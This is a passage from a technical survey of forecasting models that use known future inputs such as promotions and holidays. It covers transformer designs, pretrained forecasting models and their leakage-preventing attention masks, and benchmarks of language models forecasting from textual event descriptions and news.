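| Day of the month | 0.116 |
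| Open | 0.095 |
| Day of the week | 0.065 |
| Regional holiday | 0.014 |

National holidays and promotions had the largest weights among the future inputs. Among the past inputs, past sales had the largest weight, 0.324, and promotions had only 0.075. The inputs include no countdown to holidays, so TFT could learn that sales rise before a holiday whose date changes each year only if other columns indicated that the holiday was near.

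The training period ran from 1 January to 1 December 2015, so each annual holiday occurred at most once and Christmas not at all. Because the roughly 135,000 series shared those holidays, they provide much less evidence about holiday effects than the same number of independent series would. The "open" column may also leak future information, because it records whether the dataset contains an entry for a given product and shop on a given day. A retailer would know about planned closures in advance, but not whether a slow-selling product will sell that day.

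A large weight does not show that an input improves accuracy. *TFT-multi* (He and Chiang, 2024) adapted TFT to forecast five vital signs of intensive-care patients. Among the inputs that change over time, medication to raise blood pressure had the largest weight, 0.192. He and Chiang then replaced the true medication record with one in which every patient received the drug continuously, and with one in which nobody did. The mean absolute error for blood pressure was 7.44 with the true record, 7.47 with continuous medication and 7.46 with none. Blood pressure forecasts were significantly higher when the input record showed that patients had received the drug, but this hardly brought them closer to the measurements.

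### MQTransformer

MQTransformer, which Eisenach and colleagues developed at Amazon, keeps the overall structure of MQ-RNN, including training from every past origin, but replaces the hand-made distances to holidays and promotions with on/off indicators. From these, it learns a description $r_t$ of the events around each week $t$. For holidays, a convolution over the indicators covers both past and future weeks. The description of the week before Christmas therefore includes information about Christmas, and the network can learn the shape of the pre-holiday rise without being given the time remaining. For a product's own promotions, however, the network encodes each week separately, so the description of one week does not include a promotion in the next.

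The network then uses these descriptions to search the past. For week $T+k$ of the horizon, the query combines the encoder's current state, the events at the origin and the events planned for that week:

$$q = [\,h_T;\; r_T;\; r_{T+k}\,], \qquad \text{key}_s = [\,h_s;\; r_s\,], \qquad \text{value}_s = h_s.$$

If the shop plans a promotion for week $T+2$ and held one in week $T-3$, the keys and the query can match, and the forecast draws on the encoder's state from the earlier promotion. Eisenach and colleagues contrast this with TFT, which they describe as producing a single context for all horizons. That is true of the state TFT's encoder passes to its decoder, but TFT's attention layer computes a separate average for each forecast day.

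Another attention layer compares successive forecasts for the same target week. It gives the network its earlier forecasts and the demand observed since, which helps reduce unnecessary swings, such as forecasts for one week that alternate between 40 and 60 units while demand is steady at 50. MQTransformer reduced this excess volatility relative to MQ-CNN by 67% for P50 forecasts and 95% for P90 forecasts.

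Eisenach and colleagues trained MQTransformer and MQ-CNN on three years of demand for about 2 million Amazon products and tested them on the following year. The table shows how much lower MQTransformer's quantile loss was than MQ-CNN's for horizons of up to six weeks.

| Weeks | P50 | P90 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | 9% |
| Three seasonal peaks | 8% to 20% | 15% to 33% |
| Three types of promotion | 9% to 24% | 25% to 46% |
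| After a peak | 3% | 4% |

Over the full 52-week horizon the gains were smaller: 2.3% for P50 and 5.5% for P90 across all weeks, and at most 25% during promotions. As in the example of random promotions, the average over all weeks hides most of the improvement. Both networks had the same event information, so the gains come from using it better. The search for similar past weeks did not always help on its own. Without the layer that compares successive forecasts, the median loss for one type of promotion was 7.5% higher than MQ-CNN's.

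On the Favorita data, MQTransformer had a P50 loss of 0.256, compared with 0.354 for TFT. Eisenach and colleagues report this as a 38% improvement, but MQTransformer's loss is 28% lower than TFT's; 38% is how much higher TFT's loss is. MQ-CNN, which has no attention layer, also did better than TFT, with 0.269. The amount of training data could explain part of the difference, since both Amazon networks trained on all 20 million available windows and TFT on only 450,000. But when Eisenach and colleagues retrained MQTransformer on 450,000 windows, its loss rose only to 0.2645. TFT's lead over MQ-RNN on these data is much smaller, at about 7%. The Amazon design also trains faster. One pass through the 20 million windows took 5 minutes on one graphics processor, while TFT needed 13 minutes for its 450,000, although different software accounts for some of the gap.

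### CITRAS

Many recent transformers for time series work on patches, short blocks of consecutive values. *CITRAS* (Yamaguchi, Suemitsu and Wei, 2025), developed at Hitachi, adds future inputs to such a network. It cuts each hourly series into 24-hour patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It predicts the target's next patch from each token, much as a language model predicts the next word. One attention layer connects the patches of a single series over time, and another connects the target's token for a given day with the covariates' tokens for the same day.

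This pairing by day leaves out the most useful part of a known-future covariate. Suppose tomorrow is a public holiday. The holiday column has a token for tomorrow, but the target does not, so there is nothing to pair it with. CITRAS solves this by taking the key and the value from different days. For a known-future covariate on day $i$,

$$\text{key}_i = H_i, \qquad \text{value}_i = H_{i+1},$$

where $H_i$ is the covariate's token for that day. The network uses today's tokens to estimate how strongly the target depends on the holiday column, then applies that weight to tomorrow's entry. Past-only covariates keep their key and value from the same day, so no unavailable information enters.

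The estimate is poor when today is an ordinary day, because a holiday column full of zeros reveals little about the effect of holidays. CITRAS therefore smooths the attention scores over time:

$$A_i = \alpha \tilde{A}_i + (1-\alpha) A_{i-1},$$

where $\tilde{A}_i$ is the day's own score and $\alpha$ is a constant, with good results at about 0.2. A high score from an earlier holiday then carries over to later days. In the tests, however, the network received only the past seven days, so the smoothing could carry over a holiday from last week but not from last year. Anything else it uses about holidays has to come from the weights it learned in training.

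CITRAS forecasts a whole patch at once from the covariates' values for that patch. The forecast for early hours can therefore depend on events later in the patch, which TFT's mask would prevent. Events in the following patch have no effect. With one-week patches starting on Mondays, a coffee shop's forecast could capture a dip on the Wednesday before a Thursday promotion, but not one on the Sunday before a Monday promotion.

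Yamaguchi and colleagues tested CITRAS with and without the future values of the known covariates, using a 24-hour horizon. The data were the five electricity markets used for N-BEATSx, electricity demand in Panama, and bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The table gives mean squared errors on rescaled data, averaged over three training runs except for the bicycle result without future values, which comes from a single run.

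| Dataset | CITRAS, no future values | CITRAS, with future values | Reduction | TFT, with future values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | 0.227 | 0.172 | 24% | 0.193 |
| PJM | 0.090 | 0.063 | 30% | 0.084 |
| Belgium | 0.405 | 0.363 | 10% | 0.386 |
| France | 0.407 | 0.360 | 12% | 0.373 |
| Germany | 0.420 | 0.219 | 48% | 0.270 |
| Panama demand | 0.087 | 0.071 | 18% | 0.090 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.289 | 0.282 | 2% | 0.375 |

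This is close to the comparison that the experiments with TFT lacked, because the same design runs with and without the future rows. As with N-BEATSx, the gain is largest in Germany. Bicycle rentals gain almost nothing. Their future inputs are only the holiday, weekday and working-day columns, and a week of hourly rentals already shows much of that pattern. Panama's future inputs are also only calendar columns, for holidays, school days and weekends. There, mean absolute error fell by 6%, from 0.206 to 0.194, and squared error fell by 18%. Squared error gives more weight to large misses, so its larger reduction suggests that the calendar inputs removed a few big errors, probably on holidays.

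CITRAS had a lower squared error than TFT on all seven datasets, by 3% in France and 25% in PJM. The 25% gap on bicycle rentals is less certain, because TFT's error there had a standard deviation of 0.068 across training runs.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also argue that CITRAS handles local effects such as holidays better than TimeXer, a 2024 transformer that compresses each covariate's whole path into one token. They say that a single token can't place such an effect on the right hours. Their example plots support this, but on the Panama data, where holidays matter, both models had a squared error of 0.071.

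Published comparisons also disagree about which transformers accept future inputs. *XMatch* (2026) lists TimeXer among the models with built-in support for them. *SLiDE* (2026) points out that the original TimeXer code assumes covariates are as long as the target's history, so it can't take values beyond the forecast origin without modification. *Exogenous Dropout* (2026) describes ExoTST (2024) as treating past and future covariates as two separate kinds of input and combining them through attention. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, ExoTST always requires future values, as DeepAR does.

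## Pretrained models that infer an event's effect from the record

The networks described so far learn a promotion's effect by training on the series they will forecast, or on others from the same dataset. A pretrained forecasting model has already finished training, and its weights stay fixed when the coffee shop uses it. The shop supplies three years of sales and promotions and the next fourteen rows of the calendar. The model must infer from that record how much a discount changes coffee sales while it computes the forecast.

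### Zero-shot forecasting

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-shot forecast as one made on a dataset new to the model, with no further training, adaptation or fine-tuning by the user. Fitting a dynamic regression to the shop's record gives an estimate of the discount's effect, β, of about 40, which the shop can look up. A zero-shot model's estimate instead exists only in the network's intermediate numbers during a single forecast, and the network computes it again at the next origin. Researchers call this in-context learning, a term they also use for language models that pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt.

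The number and meaning of a pretrained model's input columns are also unknown in advance. MQ-RNN has a fixed set of inputs, so it can learn in training that the third column is a discount. For a pretrained model, the third column might be a discount, a temperature or a count of hospital patients. Chronos-2 and t0 receive the column's values but not its name, so renaming "discount" to "rainfall" would not change the forecast. Neither model accepts static covariates, so neither can take the shop's location as an input.

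The label "zero-shot" is hard to verify. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), researchers have evaluated 22 pretrained forecasting models on 401 datasets, and only about 6% of those datasets were in none of the models' training data. Even a 0.1% overlap between training and test data can shift the mean percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

### A forecast with Chronos-2

Chronos-2 is an Amazon transformer with 120 million weights. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) describe each step of a forecast in an expanded paper on the model.

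The first step is scaling, because one network has to handle packets of coffee and megawatts alike. For every series, the program subtracts the historical mean $\mu$, divides by the historical standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine:

$$\tilde{v}_t = \sinh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{v_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

The inverse hyperbolic sine is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out like a logarithm further away. Suppose coffee sales have a mean of 104 packets and a standard deviation of 15.6. A promotion day with 140 packets is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, which the function converts to 1.57. A day ten times as far from the mean would become only 3.83, which keeps extreme values from dominating the calculation. The model first converts a column of categories, such as weekdays, into numbers that reflect how each category relates to sales.

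The program then cuts each series into patches of 16 consecutive steps. The shop's 1,096 past days fill 69 patches, with eight zeros to complete the oldest one, and the fourteen future days fit into a single patch with two spare places. For each patch, a small network takes 16 scaled values, 16 numbers giving their positions in time, and 16 mask entries, and turns these 48 numbers into one token.

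The mask is 1 where a value is known and 0 where it is missing, and the program writes a zero in place of every missing value. Without the mask, that zero would look like a real observation, because after scaling zero means an exactly average day. The mask also shows the network which covariates have a known future:

| Series | History | Values over the horizon | Mask over the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
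| Coffee sales | Recorded | Zeros as filler | 0 |
| Customer count | Recorded | Zeros as filler | 0 |
| Discount | Recorded | The plan, with 20% on days 11 to 13 | 1 |

Like CITRAS, the network alternates between attention along time within one series (time attention) and attention across series at the same patch position (group attention). The user defines the groups by giving related series the same number. Group attention ignores the order of the columns.

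The layers may combine in three steps. Group attention in an old patch adds the discount dates to the sales token, which then holds both the dates and the jumps in sales. Time attention lets the empty sales token for the coming fortnight collect this information from many old patches, and group attention in the future patch adds the planned dates. Nobody can read this directly from the network, and Ansari and colleagues list extracting such links as future work. The forecast for the Wednesday before the promotion can depend on Thursday's discount, because no mask hides later patches in time and the whole fortnight is in one patch anyway.

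Finally, the network outputs 21 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, for all fourteen days in one pass. The program then reverses the scaling, so an output of 1.57 becomes about 140 packets. As with MQ-RNN, these quantiles describe each day separately.

Ansari and colleagues illustrate how Chronos-2 uses the record with the example of a shop that closes for an extended period. Without covariates, the model has no input that explains the run of zero sales, and its prediction intervals become very wide. With a column that marks open days, the intervals stay narrow during the closure and the forecast rises on the day the shop reopens. This is one selected example, but it shows the kind of inference the design allows.

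The shop can also put all its products into one group, so that the forecast for a coffee with only two past promotions can draw on the promotions of other coffees. This has the same purpose as pooling, where a chain fits one model to many products, but it happens at forecast time. On single-series tasks, grouping helped Chronos-2 most clearly in a benchmark where most histories were short.

### Learning dependence from invented series

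If every training example had the same effect, a network would memorize that effect instead of learning to estimate unknown ones. It needs millions of records in which the covariates' effects vary from one record to the next. Public collections don't provide these because most of their series have no covariates, so Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos-2 on synthetic data for every task with covariates.

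Their program first generates several unrelated series, for example by combining random trends and seasonal patterns or by simulating autoregressions. It then ties them together with a randomly chosen function. Some functions act within a single time step. From two unrelated series $u$ and $v$, the program might compute

$$a_t = 0.8\,u_t + 0.3\,v_t, \qquad b_t = v_t.$$

Suppose a program generates a training example in which series $a$ is a weighted sum that gives series $b$ a weight of 0.3. If $a$ is the target and $b$ is a covariate with a known future, a rise of 1 in $b$ raises the target by 0.3. The next example uses a different weight, or a small random neural network instead of a weighted sum. Some functions make the target respond to the covariate several steps later. The program picks at random which series have known futures, and the training loss counts only the target forecasts.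 Because the relationship changes from one example to the next, the network can reduce its error only by estimating that relationship from the history it receives.

The collection contains about 12 million such multivariate series, each 2,048 steps long, and half of the training tasks come from it. The other half use single series, most of them real.

A weighted sum of smooth curves doesn't look much like a promotion calendar, so other developers have added more specific patterns. Meyer and colleagues trained t0 partly on hand-designed patterns, including closures, spikes, interactions between covariates, early and late responses, and decoy columns with no effect. They also raised the share of multivariate series in stages from 10% to 40%, assuming that using covariates is harder than continuing a single series. *CITRAS-FM* (2026), the pretrained successor to CITRAS, instead splits a real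 target series into components and uses them to make artificial covariates.

Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026), in *TiRex-2*, tested how much this variety matters. TiRex-2 is a pretrained model from the Austrian company NXAI and the university in Linz. Its training program takes single series from a large pool, links them by one of several mechanisms, and turns some covariates into steps or on–off cycles. Podest and colleagues retrained the model with one mechanism removed at a time, and every omission lowered the skill score on fev-bench by 2 to 3 points, from 45.5%. The losses were modest, and the test doesn't show what the synthetic data still lack. *RMISC* (2026), which offers a large collection of real multivariate series as an alternative, argues that synthetic series still fall short of real ones in how they develop over time and depend on one another.

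### How later sales can leak through the calendar

Chronos-2 trains on one forecast origin per example and hides the target's values after that origin, so the network cannot copy them. Models such as t0 and TiRex-2 instead learn from every patch boundary in a series at once, much like the forking-sequences scheme. Their input therefore contains the values that the network should predict.

In t0, the sales token for patch 5 has to predict sales in patch 6, so time attention for sales runs only backwards, from a patch to earlier ones. The discounts that matter for this forecast are in patch 6 of the discount column, one patch ahead of the token that makes the forecast. CITRAS handles this offset by pairing each patch's key with the next patch's value. In t0, time attention in known-future columns instead runs in both directions, so the discount token for patch 5 can draw on patch 6, and the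 sales token for patch 5 can then get the planned discounts from that discount token.

This is safe only if the discount tokens contain nothing but discounts. Suppose instead that attention between series also ran both ways. The leak would then take this path:

1. In patch 6, the discount token takes in information from the sales token of the same patch.
2. In the next time layer, the discount token for patch 5 draws on the discount token for patch 6 and receives the sales information with it.
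3. In the next layer between series, the sales token for patch 5 draws on the discount token for patch 5.

The token that should predict the sales in patch 6 now contains those sales. Meyer and colleagues call this a two-hop leak, after the hop back in time and the hop across to the target. The network would reduce its training error by copying the sales instead of learning how discounts affect them. It can't copy them in real use, because the sales in patch 6 haven't happened yet.

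In Meyer and colleagues' t0, sales and past-only covariates take information from each other and from the known-future columns. The known-future columns take none from either, so later sales can't leak through them to an earlier patch. Customer counts, a past-only covariate, can safely contain information about sales because their time attention looks only backwards.

Podest and colleagues express their rule for TiRex-2 as a number added to the attention score between a series $i$ that looks for information and a series $j$ that supplies it:

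$$m_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \text{ is a covariate and } j \text{ is a target},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero. Podest and colleagues prove that this is enough to prevent target leakage. Covariate tokens start with no information about sales and no layer can add any, so they can't carry sales information back in time. When the model was retrained without this masking, its skill score on tasks with known-future covariates fell by 8.1 points. It fell by 6.6 points when the model was trained without any known-future covariates, so the leaky model did worse than one with no access to the plan.

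TiRex-2's rule lets known-future columns draw on past-only ones, so in training, information about a later customer count can reach an earlier sales token through the calendar columns. Its proof covers only the target's own values. Unlike TiRex-2, t0 also blocks this path.

t0 scales each day's sales with the mean and standard deviation up to that day, because scaling with the mean of the whole series would also leak later sales. It scales the known-future columns over their full length, since the shop has all those values when it makes the forecast.

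### TimesFM-3, TiRex-2 and TabPFN-TS

Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, handles the alignment problem when it builds the tokens. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a "lookahead" in which each token of a known-future covariate joins the current patch of 32 steps to future patches. The discount token for patch 5 therefore includes patch 6's discounts, which the sales token for patch 5 can use. Time attention runs strictly backwards for every series, including the calendar. Attention between series is unrestricted, which would be dangerous in t0 but is safe here because no layer moves information to an earlier patch. The model can anticipate only events within the lookahead, whereas t0 has access to the whole calendar. Like Chronos-2, it forecasts the whole horizon in one pass from blank placeholders. In Jain and Sen's example of an ice cream shop, the model adds about 20%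 to forecast sales on each planned promotion day, while the version without covariates continues the weekly pattern.

TiRex-2 replaces time attention with a recurrent network, a modern relative of the LSTM. The network processes sales and customer counts from past to future. It processes the calendar in both directions and merges the results. When Podest and colleagues removed the backward pass, the skill score on tasks with known-future covariates fell by 4.6 points. The recurrent design lets the shop add new sales figures without recomputing the past, and each update takes the same amount of computation however long the record is. But if a plan or weather forecast changes, the model must recompute every state that depends on the old values.

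TiRex-2 also leaves columns of zeros and ones as they are instead of standardising them. Standardising would put the two values $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ apart, where $p$ is the share of ones. The gap would be 3.3 for promotions on 10% of days and 19 for three Christmases in 1,096 days, although both columns only mark whether an event occurs. The change made almost no difference on fev-bench as a whole, but it improved results by 0.4 points on 43 tasks with short histories.

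*FETS Benchmark* (2026) describes TabPFN-TS as an extension of TabPFN, a transformer for ordinary tables that its developers pretrained purely on synthetic data. Each day becomes one row, with columns for time features, such as the weekday and a running count of days, and for covariates such as the discount. Past rows include the sales figure, and the network fills in the missing figures for future rows by comparing them with past ones. The table resembles the one for gradient-boosted trees, but it has no columns of earlier sales, and the network is not fitted to it. Known future covariates are easy to include because a planned discount is just another cell. TabPFN-TS has no place for customer counts because they would be empty in every row to be forecast.

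### Adding covariates to a model that lacks them

Many pretrained models accept only the target's past values. Researchers have built adapters that let these models use covariates, usually while keeping the original weights frozen. ChronosX (2025) attaches small modules that feed past and future covariates into models such as the first Chronos. Podest and colleagues list other adapters that split the series into parts, add trainable layers between series, or run a regression on the covariates at forecast time.

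The regression approach is the easiest to follow. The program regresses coffee sales on the discount column and finds an effect of 40 packets. It subtracts 40 from sales on every past promotion day, lets the pretrained model forecast the cleaned series, and adds 40 back on days 11 to 13. This is close to dynamic regression with a large network in place of the ARIMA part. It misses any change in the effect that the analyst has not represented with a column. Adapters with trainable modules can learn more complicated responses, but the shop must train them on its own data, so the forecast is no longer zero-shot in Ansari and colleagues' sense.

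### How much of the record the models use

Simulations can measure how well the models infer an effect, because the best possible error is known. Podest and colleagues made the target the scaled sum of 128 independent series plus a little noise, then gave the models 2,048 past steps and all 128 series as known-future covariates. A perfect forecast has a mean squared error of 0.09, and an ordinary regression on the same record should reach about 0.10. Without covariates, both TiRex-2 and Chronos-2 had an error of 1.08. With all 128, the error fell to 0.82 for TiRex-2 and 1.00 for Chronos-2. The test is severe, since few shops have 128 equally important inputs, but it shows that zero-shot inference can be much less accurate than fitting a model when the effect is spread over many columns.

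Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested a simpler relationship. Their targets include random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A random walk's past does not help predict its next direction, so the best forecast without other information is the last value. The models received 208 past steps and had to forecast the next 48. They also received a past-only covariate that was an exact copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, so its last 48 recorded values were the correct forecast.

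A model that copied the leading covariate series would have no error. Giving Chronos-2 the covariate reduced its error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last value. Moirai and Toto, two other pretrained models, also gained very little from such series.

In a separate check, Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 an unshifted copy of the target as a known-future covariate. The forecast followed the random walk almost perfectly, although they show this only in an example plot. So Chronos-2 can use the values when they are in the horizon, but not when the same information lies in the past. However, this covariate differs from the one in the first test not only in having a known future but also in lining up with the target step by step. In the first test, each value sits 48 steps, or three patches, away from the one it predicts. Group attention connects only patches at the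 same position, so Chronos-2 would have to move the values three patches along the covariate's own row before passing them to the target.

Other evidence suggests that the shift matters more than the label. Podest and colleagues ran a similar test with a slightly noisy copy of the target and varied the shift. Even when they supplied the copy to Chronos-2 as a known-future covariate, the model did no better beyond a certain shift than with no covariate. TiRex-2 kept gaining over a wider range of shifts. Toto and two other models that accept only past covariates improved when the copy ran ahead of the target, which conflicts with the near-zero gains that Ghoroghchian and colleagues found for Toto. When Meyer and colleagues shifted the load and generation forecasts in a German electricity price task by 16 hours, t0's quantile loss roughly doubled.

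Chronos-2 can handle some delayed effects. In another simulation by Podest and colleagues, the target responded late to a noisy covariate, and including the covariate cut Chronos-2's mean absolute error from 2.11 to 0.77. The history was about 2,000 steps long instead of 208, which may have made the delay easier to detect.

Results from fine-tuning, or continued training on new examples, support the view that the network can use a shifted series. Ghoroghchian and colleagues reduced Chronos-2's error relative to the last-value forecast by 24% when they fine-tuned it on random series with leading copies. Fine-tuning it on their whole suite of simple patterns reduced the error on leading copies by less than 2%. They suspect a limit in the architecture, but say longer or different fine-tuning might help.

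They also used real data from two gauges on the Delaware River, about 100 miles apart, where changes in water level reach the lower gauge roughly 14 hours after the upper one. Adding the upper gauge's data cut the MASE of DLinear, a linear model with 840 weights trained on the river data, from 8.82 to 6.69. Chronos-2 improved only from 7.16 to 6.74. It made much less use of the upper gauge, but its final error was almost the same because it forecast better from the lower gauge's history alone.

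An analyst who knows the delay can avoid the problem. If the coffee shop's sales follow a sister shop's by fourteen days, the analyst can shift the sister shop's column forward fourteen days and supply it as a known-future covariate. The sister shop's last fourteen days of recorded sales then cover the horizon, and each value lines up with the day it helps to predict.

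## Events described in words

All the models so far take information about the future as columns of numbers, but many announcements arrive as text, such as a strike notice, a letter about roadworks or a new rule. Suppose the council writes to the coffee shop to say it will close the street to cars from Monday to Wednesday of the second week, but that customers can still come on foot. The shop's three-year record contains no earlier road closure.

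### What an indicator leaves out

The analyst could add a road-closure column with a 1 on the three future days and a 0 on every other day. Because the column is 0 on every past day, a regression cannot estimate its coefficient and a gradient-boosted tree cannot split on it. Both models therefore forecast the three days as if the street were open. A pretrained model such as Chronos-2 might adjust its forecast, but a lone 1 doesn't show whether sales will halve or stop. Using a single column for every kind of closure fails in the same way as using one column for unlike holidays. If the shop once lost a whole day's sales to a burst pipe, the regression would now forecast almost no sales for three days.

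The letter gives the cause of the disruption and says the shop will stay accessible. If a third of customers come by car, sales might fall from 100 packets to about 67, an estimate that doesn't require data from an earlier closure. A language model can do the same calculation if its prompt includes the share of customers who drive. Otherwise it has to use a plausible figure from its training, which is a much weaker basis for the forecast.

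Indicators also lose information about familiar events. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *EventCast* that two online sales events can differ drastically if one offers free shipping with no minimum order and the other requires a one-dollar minimum. Their system, which has run in production at ByteDance since March 2025, gives a language model the company's planning records for a future date, along with fixed questions about holidays, campaign level and shipping rules. The language model writes a short summary, which a small network trained on past demand turns into a forecast.

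In event periods, the system's mean absolute error was up to 57% lower than the best industrial baseline's, and up to 87% lower than its own error without event information. The second comparison doesn't show how much text adds to a well-made set of indicators, because that baseline has no indicators either. Staff enter the plans before each campaign, so the text contains no later information as long as a backtest uses the records as they stood at the forecast origin.

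### Tasks that need the text

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that tests whether models can use such text. Its 71 tasks were written by hand, most of them from 2,644 real series on subjects such as traffic, electricity and fire service call-outs. One task gives daily withdrawals from an English cash machine and announces that its building will close for eight days. Williams and colleagues edited the data to match, setting withdrawals to zero during the closure. In another, a heatwave raises electricity use to about five times its usual level for about three hours, and they added the spike to the data. In a third, the past data show a week of near-zero withdrawals every fortnight. The text attributes these weeks to maintenance and tells the forecaster to assume that there will be no more, whereas a numerical model would continue the pattern.

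Other members of the team reviewed each task, and eleven human annotators judged the text useful in 95% of their ratings. However, some of the text contains information from after the forecast origin. One task states upper and lower bounds that Williams and colleagues calculated from the values to be forecast, and the heatwave text reports the peak in the past tense. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model applies a true and often precise statement about the future. Real announcements often leave out the size of the effect, and some turn out to be wrong.

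The score builds on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the quantile loss averaged over all levels between 0 and 1. It gives extra weight to the region of interest $I$, the steps that the text affects:

$$\text{RCRPS} = \alpha\left[\frac{1}{2|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\text{CRPS}_i + \frac{1}{2|\neg I|}\sum_{i\notin I}\text{CRPS}_i + \beta\,\text{CRPS}(v, 0)\right].$$

Here $\neg I$ is the rest of the horizon, and $\alpha$ puts tasks on a common scale. The last term penalises forecasts that break a limit stated in the text; $v$ measures the violation, and $\beta = 10$. For the coffee shop, the three days of the road closure would count as much as the other eleven days combined. When the text affects every step, all steps have equal weight.

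The simplest method is direct prompting, which means giving a language model the record and the text and asking it for a value at each future time. Repeating this 25 times gives a distribution. The table shows average scores, where lower is better, on all tasks and on those whose text describes the future.

| Model | All tasks, no text | All tasks, with text | Future-information tasks, no text | Future-information tasks, with text |
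|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.473 | 0.159 | 0.392 | 0.075 |
| GPT-4o | 0.441 | 0.274 | 0.376 | 0.121 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.305 | 0.463 | 0.236 | 0.218 |
| Chronos-Large | 0.326 | – | 0.379 | – |
| ARIMA | 0.475 | – | 0.350 | – |

The text reduced the error of Llama-3.1-405B, the largest open model in the test, by two thirds overall and by 81% on tasks with information about the future. Llama was more accurate than Chronos-Large, an earlier numerical model in the Chronos family, only with the text. The smallest language model did worse with the text. Ordinary forecasters should expect smaller gains, because every task in the test needs its text and the score gives extra weight to the steps that the text affects.

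Language models can also rely on text they should discount. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-4o to forecast a county's unemployment rate from a short record and the rate for its state. The error was 0.058 with the state's data and 0.056 when a false label attributed the same data to another state. It was 0.197 with actual data from another state and 0.263 with no state data. GPT-4o apparently used whatever numbers it received and ignored the label, although this test had only five cases.

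### Correct explanations, unchanged forecasts

*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same benchmark. Including the text lowered the average score from 0.509 to 0.114 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.457 to 0.108 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.504 to 0.271 for GPT-5.2. Chronos-Large scored 0.492. Some models scored quite differently in the two papers, so these figures don't belong in the table above.

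They also asked each model to explain how the text should change the forecast before producing the numbers. Three language models compared the explanations with reference answers, and agreed with human evaluators on more than 90% of a sample. Ashok and colleagues counted a forecast as improved if the text reduced the error in the region of interest by at least half. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, produced both a correct explanation and an improved forecast in 75% of tasks. In some other tasks, the explanation was correct but the forecast did not improve enough. Ashok and colleagues call this the "Execution Gap", and found it even in the largest models. For the coffee shop, a model's explanation might be that sales will fall while the street is closed to cars, but its forecast might still be 100 packets a day.

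Ashok and colleagues found that adding one worked example to the prompt often helped. The example was an earlier case of the same kind, with its own record, text and outcome. A shop might similarly include its last road closure. Error fell by 48% for GPT-4o and 25% for Llama-3.1-405B, but by only 4% to 7% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and not at all for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In all these tasks, someone has already selected the relevant text. *Dr-CiK* (2026) instead requires the forecaster to find the relevant facts in a collection of documents.

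### Forecasting from news

*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested forecasts that use real news. For each forecast origin, a language model searched the web for events relevant to the target, which might be electricity demand or the weather in a large city. The forecasters then received fourteen days of data, with or without the events. The table gives mean absolute errors on rescaled data for the next three days.

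| Target | Claude Opus 5, no news | Claude Opus 5, with news | Chronos-2, no news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, hourly | 0.484 | 0.423 | 0.474 |
| Electricity, daily highs and lows | 0.926 | 0.753 | 1.014 |
| Weather, hourly | 0.808 | 0.639 | 0.693 |
| Weather, daily highs and lows | 1.016 | 0.707 | 1.032 |

News reduced the error of all five language models on all of these targets. But even with news, only Claude Opus 5 beat Chronos-2 on the hourly series. Four of the five beat it on both daily highs and daily lows. This may be partly because a three-day forecast of highs and lows needs only six numbers, while an hourly one needs 72.

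The comparison favours text in two ways. Fourteen days is a short record for Chronos-2, which can use years of data. The weather news probably included published forecasts, which Chronos-2 could have used as a known-future column. For share prices, repeating the last price was more accurate than any of the models, with or without news.

Keeping later information out of a news search is difficult, because an article with the wrong date can reveal the outcome. Tan and colleagues limited the search to items published no later than the forecast origin, then kept an event only if two other language models agreed that it was genuine and agreed on when it became public. They asked 47 specialists to check 500 cases. The share containing information from after the origin was 8.6% without the model check and 1.6% with it. Of the eight cases that made up the 1.6%, five were off by a single day.

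*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of yes-or-no questions, uses a simpler rule. It dates each article by when a web crawler saved it, because publishers' dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. A crawler can't save an article before it exists, so an error in this date can only make the article seem newer than it is.

The specialists also checked the search model's explanations of why each event would affect the target and agreed with only 17% of them, so Tan and colleagues left the explanations out of the forecasters' inputs. A stated cause helps only if the model links it correctly to the target, and that link is rarely as clear in general news as in a letter about the shop's own street.

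### Outcomes in the training data

A language model may have read about the outcome during training, in which case a backtest measures recall rather than forecasting skill. Tan and colleagues found that models predicting the direction of share prices performed on average 147% better in 2023 and early 2024, before their training data ended, than in the months afterwards. Some of this gap could come from differences between the two periods, but it is still a strong reason to test only on data from after the training data ended, as they did in their main results.

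Williams and colleagues used weaker safeguards for some of their tasks. They took traffic and unemployment data from 2024, after the models they tested had been trained, and turned raw fire service logs into monthly counts that had not been published before. For older public series, they shifted the dates by a day or added noise with a standard deviation equal to 3% of the data's, which would hardly disguise a series the model had seen. Data from 2024 may also be in the training data of the newer models that Ashok and colleagues tested.

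Two facts reduce the concern that models had memorised the outcomes. No model can recall a heatwave spike that Williams and colleagues invented. A model that knew the outcomes should also forecast well without the text, but most did no better than numerical models when the text was removed. This second point is not conclusive, because the text often names the place and the quantity, which might help a model recognise a series it wouldn't recognise from the numbers alone.

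### Long outputs and large errors

Writing out a forecast number by number is slow, and a single error can ruin it. In Williams and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's error exceeded five times the range of the true values in 5 of 355 cases, including one whose text used scientific notation. Llama-3.1-405B had no such failures. Each GPT-4o case cost about 0.29 Canadian dollars, so forecasting the 5,390 sales series in the Rohlik task once would cost about 1,550.

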